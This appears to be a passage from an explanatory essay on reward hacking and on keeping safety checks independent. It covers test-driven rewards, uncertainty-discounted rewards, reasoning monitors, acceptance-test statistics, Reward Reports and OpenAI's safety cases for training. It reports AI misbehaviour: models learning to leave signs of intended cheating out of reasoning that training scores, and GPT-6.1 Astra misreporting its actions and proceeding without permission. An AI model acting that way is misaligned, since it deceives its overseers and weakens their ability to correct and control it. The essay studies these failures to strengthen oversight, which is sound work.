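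On several simulated bodies, the test-driven method matched or beat a standard algorithm trained on the simulator's hand-written rewards, though it improved more slowly at first. In the running task, the hand-written reward gave height three times the weight of uprightness, yet the policy trained on it ran upright without standing tall enough. The test-driven policy ran as fast and met both the height and uprightness requirements. With a different learning algorithm, the method did about as well as hand-written rewards on some tasks and much worse on others.

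Yu and colleagues also plotted the walker's behaviour over time and found that all three quantities were less steady under the test-driven policy. None of the tests measured steadiness, so the researchers suggest adding one that does, for instance by measuring how much the height varies. This should make the walker steadier, but it would also make another possible check part of the training, and somebody would still need to look for further faults by some other means.

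### Discounting rewards that nobody is sure of

Another approach keeps the written reward but gives it less weight where it seems unreliable. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, scores each action by

J = μ / [1 + λ(ασₘ + βσₕ)]

where μ is the average of several estimates of the action's value, σₘ is how much those estimates disagree, and σₕ is how much human annotators disagree about the reward. The constants λ, α and β set the strength of the discount. With Singha's usual values of 2, 0.5 and 0.5, the formula is μ/(1 + σₘ + σₕ). An action worth 8 with a total disagreement of 1.5 scores 3.2, and one worth 5 with a disagreement of 0.2 scores 4.2, so the program chooses the second.

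The main experiment used a ten-by-ten grid with a goal worth 10 points, three traps that wrongly gave 4 points, and a penalty of 0.1 for an ordinary step. Over the last 100 episodes, a standard program visited the traps 4,289.5 times on average. The program with discounting visited them 274 times, or 93.6% fewer. Three methods that limit or penalise a policy in other ways did no better than the standard program.

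The average reward also fell, from 165.87 to 1.23. Singha treats this as a sign of success because the traps had supplied most of the reward. But 274 trap visits in 100 episodes add about 11 points per episode, and 80 steps without reaching the goal subtract about 8, which leaves 3. A program that regularly reached the goal and earned its 10 points would have averaged far more than 1.23, so this one seems to have learned to avoid the traps without learning the task. The figures are also not entirely reliable. Another table gives 141 and 10 trap visits for a grid of the same size. For a smaller grid, Singha reports observed and true returns of 9.1 and −4.0 but gives the gap between them as 3.2 instead of 13.1.

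Singha simulated the annotators and made them disagree most at the traps. One annotator's random error had a standard deviation of 1 at the traps and 0.2 elsewhere, which gave the program a clue about where the reward was wrong. A version without annotators is better evidence, and it still cut trap visits on the smaller grid from 16.2 to 4. The full method cut them to about zero.

Dividing by uncertainty raises negative values when it should lower them. An action worth −8 with a disagreement of 1.5 scores −3.2, which beats an action worth −5 with no disagreement, so the program would choose the worse and less certain action. Singha proves that the formula behaves sensibly for positive values only. The approach also assumes that people disagree where the reward is wrong. In the greenhouse, a dozen engineers might all approve of fast warming because none had thought about the seedlings.

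### What makes a check independent

All these methods use the designer's doubts or requirements during training, so the trained policy still needs a separate check. That check is most informative if the designer has not already used it to train the policy or to choose between candidate policies.

The separation between testing and training can fail by accident. Developers of language models monitor a model's written reasoning for signs that it intends to cheat. If training also scores the reasoning, the model may learn to leave such signs out. OpenAI found that some of the reinforcement learning for its recent models had unintentionally scored their reasoning, and it published evidence that monitoring still worked. Redwood Research, an outside reviewer, mostly agreed with the analysis. Developers therefore need to check whether a test's results have entered training, as well as decide not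 to train on them.

The people or programs checking the policy must also be able to observe what matters. Viewers of the scratching robot's recordings could not see how hard it pressed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes measuring "monitorability", or how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes from a model's reasoning and actions. It makes sense to measure this before relying on the monitor, because a clean report means little if the monitor would have missed the fault.

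Finally, somebody has to be free to reject the design, because testing achieves nothing if the release will go ahead whatever the results. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking for permission.

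OpenAI hopes to continue reinforcement learning from the same underlying model. It will presumably test the next candidate for the same two faults, and its researchers will know how the last candidate failed.

### Does repeated revision turn a check into training?

One objection is that an engineer who repeats a test after every revision is selecting designs by their test results, so this cycle of testing and revision differs from reinforcement learning only by being slower.

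How much a check loses depends partly on what it reveals. Suppose an acceptance test consists of n random simulated runs, and an engineer learns only whether her design passed all of them. After each failure she revises the design and repeats the same n runs, up to k attempts in total. There is then at most a 5% chance that she will accept a design with a failure rate above

ln(20k)/n

With 1,000 runs, this limit is 0.30% for a single attempt, 0.53% for ten attempts and 0.76% for a hundred. The increase is small because the designer learns from a failure only that the last design was not good enough. At most k designs can ever be tested in k attempts, and each bad one has a small chance of passing.

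This guarantee no longer holds if she studies the failed runs and corrects the design for those cases, because the revised design could handle all 1,000 runs and still fail on others. She needs the failed runs to find the cause, but she can then accept or reject the revised design on new ones. New random runs take little effort in a simulator, and an optimiser can search for inputs that make the revised design fail.

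New runs don't help if the revision hides the symptom that the test looks for. Take the earlier example of 100 AI systems, 10 of them good, and a test that passes 90% of good systems and fails 90% of bad ones. The 82 that fail are 81 bad systems and one good one. Suppose the developers revise all 82 and truly repair 20 of the bad ones. The value of a second test depends on what happens to the other 61:

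| The other 61 systems | Second test | Share of passing systems that are good |
|---|---|---|
| Stay as they were | Same kind as the first | 76% |
| Still bad, but no longer show the symptom | Same kind as the first | 24% |
| Still bad, but no longer show the symptom | The same, then one for a different symptom | 74% |

The last row assumes that the additional test is as accurate as the first and that the revision did not prepare the systems for it. All three rows have the same number of real repairs.

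The objection is therefore right that revising a design in response to a test makes the test less useful as a check, but how quickly this happens varies widely. Reinforcement learning may use a score thousands of times, whereas a person who revises a design five times can ask why it failed and reject a change that only improves the test result. A developer who adds each failed test to the reward and retrains the policy loses most of this advantage.

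OpenAI reports in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that when its own staff had limited use of a model for long tasks, they exposed failures that its tests before deployment had not covered. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model further, and added a system that monitors whole sequences of actions. It then restored limited access.

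To evaluate the monitoring, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. Engineers should replay old failures in this way to check that a repair stops the original fault. But OpenAI designed the safeguards after seeing failures like these, so the replay is good evidence that they work on known problems and weaker evidence that they would catch unexpected ones.

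### Keeping a record of what the system optimises

Nobody can tell from a test result alone whether the test was independent. That depends on how often the developers used the test before, what they learned from it and what they changed, so somebody has to write this down.

In 2022, Gilbert and colleagues proposed a format for such records called Reward Reports. Developers keep a Reward Report up to date for as long as the system is in use. It records what the system optimises, why the designers chose that objective, what they assumed, and how the objective and assumptions have changed. Most machine learning documentation describes a model or dataset at one moment, but Gilbert and colleagues wanted to cover effects that appear only after people start using a system and it starts changing their behaviour. They drafted examples for a chatbot, a game-playing program, a film recommender and a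 traffic controller.

This kind of record is clearly needed, because nine of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues examined described their task incompletely. With a Reward Report, a reviewer could see that designers had raised a penalty three times after failed tests, and ask for a test that played no part in those changes. However, the examples show only what a report might contain. No study appears to have compared projects with and without one, so it is unknown whether writing a report leads designers to choose better rewards or reject more policies.

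### Safety cases for training runs

A safety case goes beyond a record because developers must use it to argue for a conclusion. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. Anthropic thinks it is probably infeasible to prove mathematically that an AI system is safe, but says that a safety case should still be clear and checkable, and ideally put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

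In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* extended the idea of safety cases from deployment to training. OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run for a frontier model (one of the most capable). It called full safety cases an aspiration, because new abilities make AI models harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

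The proposed case has to cover how training avoids teaching bad behaviour, how the developers contain the model, and how they monitor it. For the reward, this means using AI agents to find and repair flawed training tasks, having people review the data, and improving the graders. Developers should also track whether a model recognises tests and changes its behaviour to suit them. The Chinese journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how the review would work:

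1. The team responsible for the run writes the safety case.
2. Somebody else writes a dissenting report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to answer it.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any of them can veto the run.
4. During training, the run pauses automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time.
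5. If a new problem might invalidate the case, such as a newly discovered security hole, the company starts a prepared plan to pause all the affected runs.

Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to verify it. After a serious incident, OpenAI would publish the results of its investigation.

These rules address the freedom to reject a design more directly than any training method does. An individual veto lets a doubtful reviewer reject a design without persuading the others, and the dissenting report makes it somebody's job to find faults. But all the reviewers with a veto work for the company that wants the model, and two of them lead research. The review also can't make old tests independent again. A dissenting report would be more useful if its writer could run new tests as well as criticise existing results.

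So far, the evidence that safety cases change outcomes comes from OpenAI. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had introduced them and now required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, and that these requirements had slowed its releases. Slower releases are a drawback for the company, so the process is apparently more than a formality, but they do not show that the models are safer. The separate effect of safety cases would also be hard to measure, because OpenAI introduced them together with other changes, such as training without live internet access.

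The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra can't settle the question either. OpenAI made the decision while it was still putting the new guidelines into practice, and it cited ordinary test results as its reasons. Better evidence would be a public count of the runs that reviewers vetoed or delayed, with their reasons, and of the serious incidents in the runs they approved.
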